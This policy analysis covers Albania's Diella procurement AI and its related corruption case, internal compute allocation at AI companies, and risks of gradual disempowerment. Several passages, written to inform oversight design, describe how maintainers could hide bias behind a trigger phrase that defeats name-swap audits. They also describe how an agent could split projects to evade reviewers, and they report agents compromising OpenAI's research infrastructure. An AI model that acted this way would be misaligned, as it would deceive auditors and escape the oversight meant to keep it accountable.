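AKSHI reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. It runs e-Albania, public databases and much of the state's other computing. In December 2025 prosecutors from SPAK, Albania's special office against corruption and organised crime, announced measures against eight people. They included AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and deputy director, Hava Delibashi, who were both placed under house arrest (Tirana Times, 2025).

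SPAK was then examining 12 tenders, mostly for maintaining state servers, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. The number later rose to 19, with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that a criminal group chose the winners in advance, inflated the value of contracts and directed millions of euros to companies linked to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). AKSHI had classified some of the contracts as state secrets, so few people could have checked them.

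The alleged methods included violence. In August 2025 several men, one of them in uniform, seized the owner of a technology company, using a car with a police siren. The owner said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He agreed, and they released him. 24 Ore's *OCCRP* summarises this account from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors suspect that the group behind the tenders organised the kidnapping.

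In April 2026 a special court ordered the seizure of about 52 assets, including apartments, forest land, luxury cars and bank accounts, estimated to be worth more than €40 million, according to Telegrafi's *SPAK sekuestron rreth 52 prona dhe llogari bankare* (2026). An appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested.

No court has convicted any of the accused. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing the OCCRP investigation, reports that prosecutors had not indicted anyone by mid-August 2026. Police arrested Agasi later that month, and he denies the accusations through his lawyer, according to Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026). The suspect tenders do not include Diella's own development, so the case is not evidence that anyone corrupted the chatbot. But it is relevant to whether the agency that controls the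 chatbot can be trusted with a system that would judge every bid in the country.

The investigation also counts in Albania's favour. Prosecutors who do not report to the prime minister investigated an agency under his authority, and Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, told Jakes that the government had not interfered. If the allegations are true, ordinary police work uncovered the rigging without help from AI.

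### What the Constitutional Court left undecided

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages about Diella in two presidential decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that had no basis in the constitution or in statute. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026). The court published its full reasons a month later.

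The court considered several bases for hearing the case and found that none applied. It can review general rules, but these passages addressed only the prime minister. It can also settle disputes over which institution holds a power, but a fifth of the members of parliament can start such a dispute only over a power of their own, and the 39 had not identified one. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) gives both reasons. The court also could not check whether Diella was eligible for office, because the decrees had not appointed it to one. It described Diella as a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently.

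The court therefore never decided whether a government may present software as a minister and give it a role in awarding contracts. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* says that the ruling did not confirm the appointment as constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented because they wanted the court to examine the substance. They argued that a minister must be a person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had ruled on questions the members had not raised, and warned that the court might treat those questions as settled if people raise them later.

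The majority did set out principles for any public body that uses AI. Public powers come from the constitution and statutes, and a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace them. The official or body that holds a power remains accountable for what it does through an AI system and may not use the technology as an excuse. The court also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight, protection against discrimination, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

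These principles answer a question that the opposition had put to the government. Briefly's *Albania, Europe's laboratory where AI combats (or hides) corruption* reports that the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the minister facilitated a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Like the American ruling on the humanities grants, the decision keeps responsibility with the officials who use the system. But the court described how such systems ought to work without examining whether AKSHI's arrangements met any of its conditions. It described Diella as a tool for processing tender data more quickly, a use that was still only planned. A company that loses a contract after the system goes into use might have a stronger case than the 39 members had, because it could point to a decision that harmed it.

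### What a machine could fix

Rama's case for the project starts from Albania's small size. He told Jakes that Albanians are all related, which makes fair dealing difficult. An official who scores bids may have a cousin at one of the companies, or may be afraid of its owner. The avatar's speech in parliament made the point that software has no relatives or friends to favour. Software also can't be frightened, which is an advantage given the alleged threats against bidders. It can apply the same standard to every bid and record how it reached each score, which tired or hurried officials often fail to do.

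Beyond scoring, a highly capable system could compare each contract's price with those of thousands of similar contracts, detect that two supposedly rival bids share the same spelling mistakes, or flag that one company had suddenly withdrawn a dozen complaints. Few audit offices have the staff to look for such patterns in every tender. If prosecutors and auditors received the warnings directly, they could carry out police-patrol oversight on a scale they could never afford with human staff.

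However, bidders can lose a tender before scoring begins. SPAK suspects Karçanaj and Delibashi of unlawfully setting criteria that helped certain companies, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. If a tender for servers requires a certificate that only one supplier holds, any honest evaluator, human or AI, has to reject the other bids. An AI that only scored bids would therefore give the contract to the chosen company and make the award look cleaner than it was. It also would not protect a competitor who had been frightened into staying silent.

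Simple statistics can miss this kind of rigging as well. Scan TV reports that Rama, speaking about the new system, said Albania did better than the European average on the share of contracts with a single bidder and on the number of bidders per tender. Those measures are useful, but a group that fixes tenders can enter a second company that is meant to lose. If parliament made the number of bidders the system's target, that number would soon rise, perhaps without any increase in competition.

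The government has also promised both that tenders will be free of corruption because a machine will judge them and that human officials will always make the final decision. These promises conflict, because companies can still bribe officials who often depart from the machine's ranking, and if officials almost never depart from it, the people who control the machine decide who wins. A workable compromise would let an official overrule the ranking only by publishing a reason, so that a bribe would leave a trace, but the ranking itself would then be the best target for corruption.

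### Capture through the builder

A small change in a scoring formula can change who wins a large contract. Suppose two companies bid to supply a hospital. Company X bids €10 million and earns full points for experience, while company Y bids €8 million and earns 60% of those points. The lower bid receives full points for price and the other receives points in proportion, so X gets 80%.

| Points available | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
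|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for price, 30 for experience | 86 | 88 | Y |
| 60 for price, 40 for experience | 88 | 84 | X |

Moving ten points from price to experience can cost the state €2 million, even though neither bid changes. If the formula were published, company Y could redo the calculation and complain. A language model that reads the bids and gives an overall judgement has no such formula, so its maintainers could produce the same shift by adding a sentence to its instructions about the value of proven suppliers. An outsider who saw only the scores could not tell.

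This differs from the capture of an economy-wide objective that Parson feared, because it doesn't require anyone to win an argument over the system's goal. Even if Parliament chose the right goal and the formal rules stayed the same, control would still pass to the people who write the instructions, select the data and install the updates. Erjon Curraj, a digital government expert, similarly told OCCRP that even the most advanced AI depends on the people who build it, feed it data, maintain it and check its results.

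Centralisation moves the risk of corruption from individual officials to the system's maintainers, and it also makes widespread corruption more likely. Suppose 100 officials each judge 50 tenders a year and five of the officials take bribes. Up to 250 of the 5,000 tenders are then corrupt. If one system judges all 5,000 and there is a 5% chance that its maintainers are corrupt, the expected number is still up to 250, but there is a 95% chance that none of the scoring is corrupt and a 5% chance that all of it could be. In the delegation model, the mean bias is the same but its variance is much greater. The chance of corruption would also probably rise above 5%, since a criminal group would pay far more for influence over every tender than for one official's favour.

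A consistent bias is in one way easier to find, because an auditor could test for it by swapping the companies' names on old bids, as in the paired test suggested for the humanities grants. But a maintainer who expected that test could make the system favour bids containing an innocent-looking phrase, and tell only the companies they want to favour to include it. Swapping the names would then leave the scores unchanged, and the system would pass. A better check is a second system, built and run by people with no connection to the first, that scores the same bids and reports large differences. Highly capable AI makes this check cheap, but the second team needs to see complete bids, so the check would not cover contracts that the state classifies as secret.

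AKSHI's own purchases raise the most direct conflict of interest. If the new system covers all public procurement and AKSHI maintains it, the agency will run the system that evaluates bids for its own contracts. PJM has an outside monitor, but Diella's builder, operator and supervisor are all under the prime minister, the only person the decree makes responsible for Diella.

The Albanian parliament can question that person, but it would learn little from questioning the avatar, which may be reading a script that officials wrote. Parliament also has no human minister for procurement AI whom it could press to resign without bringing down the rest of the government. Members who distrust the system can attack Rama over it or try to remove the whole government, but a majority will hardly ever remove a government over one bad contract. Laski's plan to let the Commons challenge departmental orders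 through votes of no confidence had the same weakness.

At present, parliament could stop the tender project with almost no disruption, because officials still do all the work. Stopping it would become harder if ministries lost the staff who know how to run a tender. About 95% of Albania's other government services are already available only through an online portal that AKSHI manages. OCCRP found a pensioner who paid a shop about $12 to print a family certificate that the state provides free. Nobody could close that portal quickly, even while prosecutors were investigating the agency's former leaders.

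Before the planned test in 2027, a statute could turn the court's general principles into specific rules for tenders. It could stop AKSHI from maintaining the system, require a permanent record of every instruction and update, and give that record to an audit office that answers to parliament. It could also end the system's mandate after two years unless parliament voted to renew it. Rama's government would have to propose these limits on itself or accept them from its own majority, and EU pressure may be its strongest reason to do so.

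## Compute inside AI companies

Albania's parliament can write rules for its tender system because the money is public. AI companies allocate private computing power (compute) to train and test new models, and voters have no say in who gets it. The systems involved are the leading general-purpose models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any deployed system in the earlier cases. They work as agents and can carry out hours of technical work from a short instruction.

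The public has a stake in these choices because people outside the companies bear many of the risks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that automated AI research could produce new means of attack before defences are ready, allow models to escape their developers' control, and leave a company using far stronger models internally than anyone outside it has. IFP acknowledges that these risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

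### How a company divides its compute

A company splits its chips between serving customers, training its next large model and running research experiments. Managers set these shares and divide the research share among teams. Within a team, researchers typically test many ideas using little compute and devote large amounts to only a few.

Suppose a team tests 16 ideas for 10 chip-hours each, gives 100 chip-hours to each of the best four, and then spends 2,000 on the winner. The first round uses 160 of 2,560 chip-hours, or about 6%. An AI agent that managed only that round would control very little compute, yet it would decide which 12 ideas to drop. The agent would have agenda power, because the head of research could choose freely but only among the four ideas it kept.

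Companies' own figures offer some clues about how much research compute AI allocates, but they don't give the share. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That fraction is weak evidence about how much agents influence decisions, because an agent can recommend dropping an idea in one sentence but may need thousands of lines of code to test it.

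OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Monitoring affects allocation because whoever watches a run has the evidence to decide whether to stop it and free its chips.

Agents have also begun to contribute ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the early training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

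At Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, Infobae reports, meaning that it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured ran without people. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made a much stronger claim in June, that humans make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Both figures could be right if most such decisions are small, such as what to try after a failed run. In a personal blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, wenbo-io describes an Anthropic test on real research sessions in which Claude Mythos's proposed next step was judged better than the human researcher's in 60% of cases. This evidence suggests that people still set the large budgets, while AI makes or shapes a growing share of the smaller choices within them.

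### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose experiments efficiently, using two agents to separate this skill from programming. The model under test, called the Researcher, described an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 chip and reported the result. The Researcher then designed the next experiment. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model's own programming skill could not raise its score.

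There were eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same Coder with the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is

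compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed

where both times are those needed to reach the same score. If an expert reaches a score in 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration comes mainly from models reaching good results faster.

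The test favours the models partly because every task had a clear score that was quick to calculate, whereas researchers at a company often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop could be due to chance with so few tasks. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which matters because an allocator that mistakes luck for progress will send compute to the wrong project.

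Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from people. More importantly, the test leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. In the delegation model's terms, it measures an allocator's skill but not its bias.

In another study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved a week of compute. Each had $3,000 to spend on AI use and spent less than half of it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own account,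 says the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, often because of tests on poor or artificial data. The team also warns that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

In TasteVal, the same Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, close to the best expert. A model can be good at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem but bad at deciding whether a line of research is worth its compute. A company could sensibly delegate the first kind of decision and keep the second, as OpenAI says it does. But newer models have overtaken Opus 4.8, so these failures are weak evidence about the limits of next year's agents.

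### What an outsider can see

Hardly anyone outside the companies can observe these decisions. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that AI research would be automated "almost entirely behind closed doors". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had the closest outside look so far. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

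Anthropic invited METR to study its internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, and it conducted about 15 interviews with staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

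METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. On average, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive. People may overestimate such gains, and even if their estimates are accurate, the company as a whole may speed up less because slower steps hold back the rest. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but was not confident that it had identified every obstacle.

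Outsiders cannot check most of how AI companies use compute internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and Anthropic, before publication, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms of access allowed Anthropic to remove anything. METR could reveal only that Anthropic had made cuts, how much access METR had received, and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, as some did.

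Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the acceleration could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The concern about speeding up competitors is a good reason to keep the details from them, but it doesn't explain why a public authority bound to secrecy should not see the details.

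Without outside access, the public depends on what companies report. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR noted in an updated review that the February report also relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later judged that the August report had understated the acceleration.

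Companies can also control what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Unlike an evaluator, a legislature can compel a company to disclose information, and thezvi urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows.

A subpoena would provide information once, but a public body needs it regularly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, including how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how a company distributes its compute, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often they subvert their instructions. Some of the metrics track what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap:

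oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose 200 experiments a week need expert review and staff review 180 of them. If AI agents raise the number that need review to 600 and better tools let staff review 400, the number of reviews more than doubles, but the number of unreviewed experiments grows from 20 to 200. A company that reported only the number of reviews would appear to be improving.

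Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets but could hide the most important case, a company that relies on AI far more than the others. If AI took part in 10% of high-stakes decisions at each of two companies and 70% at a third, the published average would be 30%. The regulator would therefore need each company's figures, even if voters saw only the average. OpenAI already publishes some measures voluntarily and supports a legal duty to report them.

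### Who can stop the work

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That summer, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. Some of the halted work then resumed under stricter controls.

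OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to fix and when to resume. But the episode shows that a company can halt this kind of training and restart it later, so lawmakers could rely on a method that already exists. They would have to specify which public official may order a halt, on what grounds, and who must agree before work resumes.

Halting work on one model may barely reduce a company's total research. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the next week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by about 2%.

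Banning AI agents from research would be much more disruptive. The median OpenAI researcher said they would trade 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months and, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. People can still do the work without agents, but going without them will become more disruptive as teams reorganise around them.

As of 4 December 2026, three major proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by the news outlet Transformer (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

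| Proposal | Visibility | Approval | Limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations | Government may block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards | Revised, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations | Required before an advanced model's release | Government may block dangerous models | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluations, plus government evaluators inside companies | Government may block dangerous models | Government may limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

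The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

The MONITOR Act has the clearest approval rule, but it applies when a model is released. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models that the company used internally. A company could let such a model choose experiments for months before asking permission to sell it. A power to block dangerous models might cover internal use, depending on how the final law defined that power.

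The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the decisions in this case, because it would put evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit the growth of capabilities. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the trend in TasteVal continued for that long, which is far from certain, models would by then be 64 times as efficient at choosing experiments.

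### Why random audits miss rare faults

Evaluators inside a company would still have to decide which decisions to examine. Agents may make thousands of choices in a week, and a natural approach is to check a random sample. Suppose a fraction q of all decisions departs from the mandate, and a reviewer who looks at such a decision recognises the fault with probability d. If reviewers check n decisions, and the sample is small compared with the total, their chance of finding at least one fault is

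P = 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

If one decision in 1,000 departs from the mandate and reviewers check 50 decisions, they have a 4.9% chance of finding a fault, even if they recognise every one they see. If they recognise only a fifth of them, the chance falls to 1.0%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, they would need to check about 3,000 decisions in the first case and 15,000 in the second.

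Bias in research decisions is hard to recognise because experts disagree about which research choices are good. Anthropic built a set of 92 comparisons between AI safety research proposals, based on the preferences of experienced researchers, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A reviewer will therefore often be unable to tell a biased decision from a reasonable one.

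Reviewers are more likely to find faults if they concentrate on the decisions that use the most compute. Suppose there are 100,000 decisions and 100 faults, and half of the faults are among the 1,000 largest decisions. A random check of 50 of those large decisions has a 92% chance of finding a fault if reviewers recognise every fault they see, and a 39% chance if they recognise a fifth of them. But an agent that knew reviewers concentrated on large decisions could avoid scrutiny by splitting a large project into many small ones.

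An AI reviewer could check all 100,000 decisions. If 100 were faulty, and the reviewer detected a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the sound decisions, it would raise 20 correct alarms and 999 false ones. People would have to investigate about 51 alarms for each fault they found. The reviewer might also miss the same kinds of faults as the agents it was checking, especially if the same company had trained both.

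Checking total compute use is simpler than reviewing individual allocation decisions. If a company had promised to spend 20% of its research compute on safety and the chips' usage records showed 14%, an evaluator would know that it had fallen short without having to identify a bad decision. This works only if somebody has set the shares in advance, the usage records are reliable, and outsiders can verify what counts as safety research.

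### Redirecting compute instead of halting it

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP considers "pacing" too vague to be a policy and proposes a conditional version. After careful analysis, the government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers, developing new applications, making AI safer, or helping society withstand attacks and accidents.

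Redirecting chips has a political advantage over a shutdown. As with Parson's Pigovian Max, the government's threat is more credible because it is milder. The chips would not stand idle, and companies would still earn money from much of the compute.

OpenAI's experience in August shows why it matters where freed compute goes. Its restrictions freed chips from Astra, but much of that compute went to training and experiments on other models. A rule that only discouraged one dangerous activity could have the same effect. Naming permitted uses instead would invite companies to relabel their work. For example, research on making a model follow complicated instructions may make it both safer and more useful as a researcher.

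Someone also has to determine when a company has passed the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A forecast allows earlier action, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the people who make it. If a company would lose its best research compute by passing the threshold, it would have reason to forecast less progress.

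IFP's recommendations address part of this problem. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and programmes to develop ways of verifying how chips are used. IFP has not set the thresholds, and it leaves open whether the government should influence where the compute goes. The recommendations would need legislation or further government decisions to take effect.

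### Objections to public control

Public control of compute can apply to larger quantities and exceptional events instead of individual experiments. An official who had to approve every experiment would greatly slow research, and would probably approve most requests without understanding them. A regulator could set a limit on compute for a dangerous type of research, let the company's AI agents divide it freely, and require approval only to exceed the limit. Such a rule can govern thousands of decisions an hour. But a law may take years to change, so legislators would have to let the regulator adjust limits within a range and require a new vote when that authority expired.

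A more serious difficulty is that training methods are valuable secrets, and every additional person who sees them could leak them to a rival or a foreign government. Confidential access reduces this risk, as it does for PJM's market monitor, which sees offers that power companies hide from one another. But voters could not check a regulator if all its evidence were secret. A small committee of legislators could see that evidence, and the regulator could publish each company's threshold results without explaining the methods behind them.

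A company that accepts limits may also fall behind one that does not. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. A law that applied to every American company would solve this problem among them better than a voluntary promise, because none could gain by leaving the agreement. It would not bind companies in China, so IFP recommends talks with Beijing, research into verification and tighter controls on chip exports, to give the United States more time. Those controls could make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach, and there is not yet a verification system that both governments trust.

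An administration could also abuse the power to redirect compute. It could declare a critic's research risky while leaving an ally's alone, or send chips to its own surveillance projects. The cancelled humanities grants show that officials can claim authority a statute never gave them and use it against views they disfavour. IFP includes the risk of misuse among its criteria for new policies. Congress could reduce that risk by basing the thresholds on measurable activities, applying them to every company, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. It could also forbid the regulator from directing freed compute to any particular project or customer.

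These limits would make the regulator slower and leave some dangerous cases outside its authority. Leaving all the power with the companies is also politically risky, because a company that controls the most capable systems could turn economic power into political power. A narrow authority to inspect and halt research would be less dangerous than a general authority to choose what the companies work on. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities falls between the two, so its safety would depend on how precisely Congress defined what the government may limit and when.

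## A state that no longer depends on its citizens

A subpoena to an AI company has force because officials, judges and police will act on it. Governments respect parliaments and voters partly because they need citizens to do the work, pay taxes and staff offices. If AI took over most of those tasks, an elected body could keep every legal power over an allocator but lose the means to enforce them. This scenario assumes AI systems that can do nearly all human mental work cheaply and on a large scale. The leading models of late 2026 do a growing share of that work, but no government relies on them to function.

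### Why decisions would move to the centre

*AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains why highly capable AI might take decisions away from the people on the spot. It starts from an economic theory of ownership. No contract can cover every event, so whoever owns an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Owning the asset strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining, which gives them more reason to put in effort that no contract can specify.

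In their simplest model, a headquarters works with two managers, who might each run a café. A manager can invest effort, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The three divide the income according to what each would add to every possible partnership, but the managers cannot form one without headquarters. Who should own the cafés depends on two numbers. λ is the factor by which the value of a manager's effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value that a manager could still realise alone.

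Let v be the value of a little extra effort when headquarters and one manager run a single café. If headquarters owns both cafés, this partnership contributes λv/6 to the manager's incentive. If the manager owns the café, the partnership contributes only v/6, but the option of working alone adds αv/2. The rest of the manager's incentive is the same either way, and headquarters never has a weaker incentive when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more in total if

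λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6.

So far, headquarters in the model can use a café without its manager. Hayek's knowledge problem arises when only the manager knows how to run the café well and cannot pass that knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a second café whose manager is absent, and total income is higher if the managers own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much of this knowledge transferable by learning from sales records, sensors and transcripts of experienced staff at work. The condition above would then apply again.

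Headquarters also has to process what it learns. Suppose there are N similar cafés and it can handle only K of them. Central ownership is then certain to win if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 20 cafés needs a λ above 6.0. If AI lets it handle all 100, a λ above 1.2 is enough.

"Win" here means a larger total income. The model leaves out the possibility that headquarters has different goals from everyone else, which is called bias in the delegation model. It can therefore show why an owner, a voter or a minister might agree to centralise, but not whether they would like what the centre did afterwards.

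Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from American retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to choose what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Across the private sector, that measure has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology have also grown larger.

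These trends fit the model, but they began long before highly capable AI, and weaker merger control could have produced some of the same concentration. They also concern companies, and a shop manager who loses discretion can look for another employer more easily than a citizen can look for another state.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, Goldfarb replies that AI could also move decisions away from the centre. Head offices also have knowledge that is hard to transfer, about marketing and supply chains, while local staff often follow a manual. If AI gave a café owner that knowledge, the owner could leave the chain. One person with AI might do the work of whole departments, and the technology may spread fast. By late 2024, 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies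 from a model of the firm.

In the model's terms, Goldfarb expects AI to raise α as well as K. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.7, λ would have to exceed 3.1 rather than 1.6 in the two-café case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards, but they expect the gains from coordination to favour the centre wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another. Nobody has measured these numbers for an economy with highly capable AI, so whether it would favour the centre remains an open question.

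Even Goldfarb's outcome could leave a state less dependent on most of its people. Both papers mention a prediction by OpenAI head Sam Altman that AI will produce one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Goldfarb points out that such a person could compete with large corporations, which would spread economic power. But the company would pay no wages, so the state would collect tax from one owner instead of thousands of employees.

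### Keeping the vote and losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They say economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A government that treats its population badly enough runs short of workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

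Competition then drives companies and states to replace people. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that does not, and a state that keeps human officials and soldiers may fear falling behind its rivals. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. As people become less necessary, both reasons for serving them weaken, and AI more effectively pursues whatever existing incentives reward, including things that harm people. Losses in one area also spread to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers, for example, can lobby for laws that let them replace more. In the final stage of the argument, people can no longer command resources or influence events, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly lead to human extinction.

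"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that AI could change a state's relationship with its citizens in three ways. A government that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to educate its people or protect their freedoms. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government has to keep them and their families loyal, but it would not have to do this if it used autonomous weapons. And if AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may be unable to exercise their rights without AI.

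Citizens could keep formal control of a government while their power to enforce it weakens. Suppose a government could gain the equivalent of 20 billion euros a year by ignoring an election result, and that strikes and tax refusal would stop half of the revenue that depends on citizens. If citizens supply 80 billion of its 100 billion euros in revenue, the government would lose 40 billion by ignoring the result, which is more than it would gain. If they supply 30 billion and AI companies supply the rest, it would lose 15 billion, which is less than it would gain, even though the constitution, parliament and voting system are the same.

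Parliament may struggle to investigate an AI system's allocation decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such decisions may be too complex for people to review, and that any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". Suppose members ask why the system cut a hospital's budget. The system writes an explanation, members use a second system to check it, and they vote based on the second system's summary.

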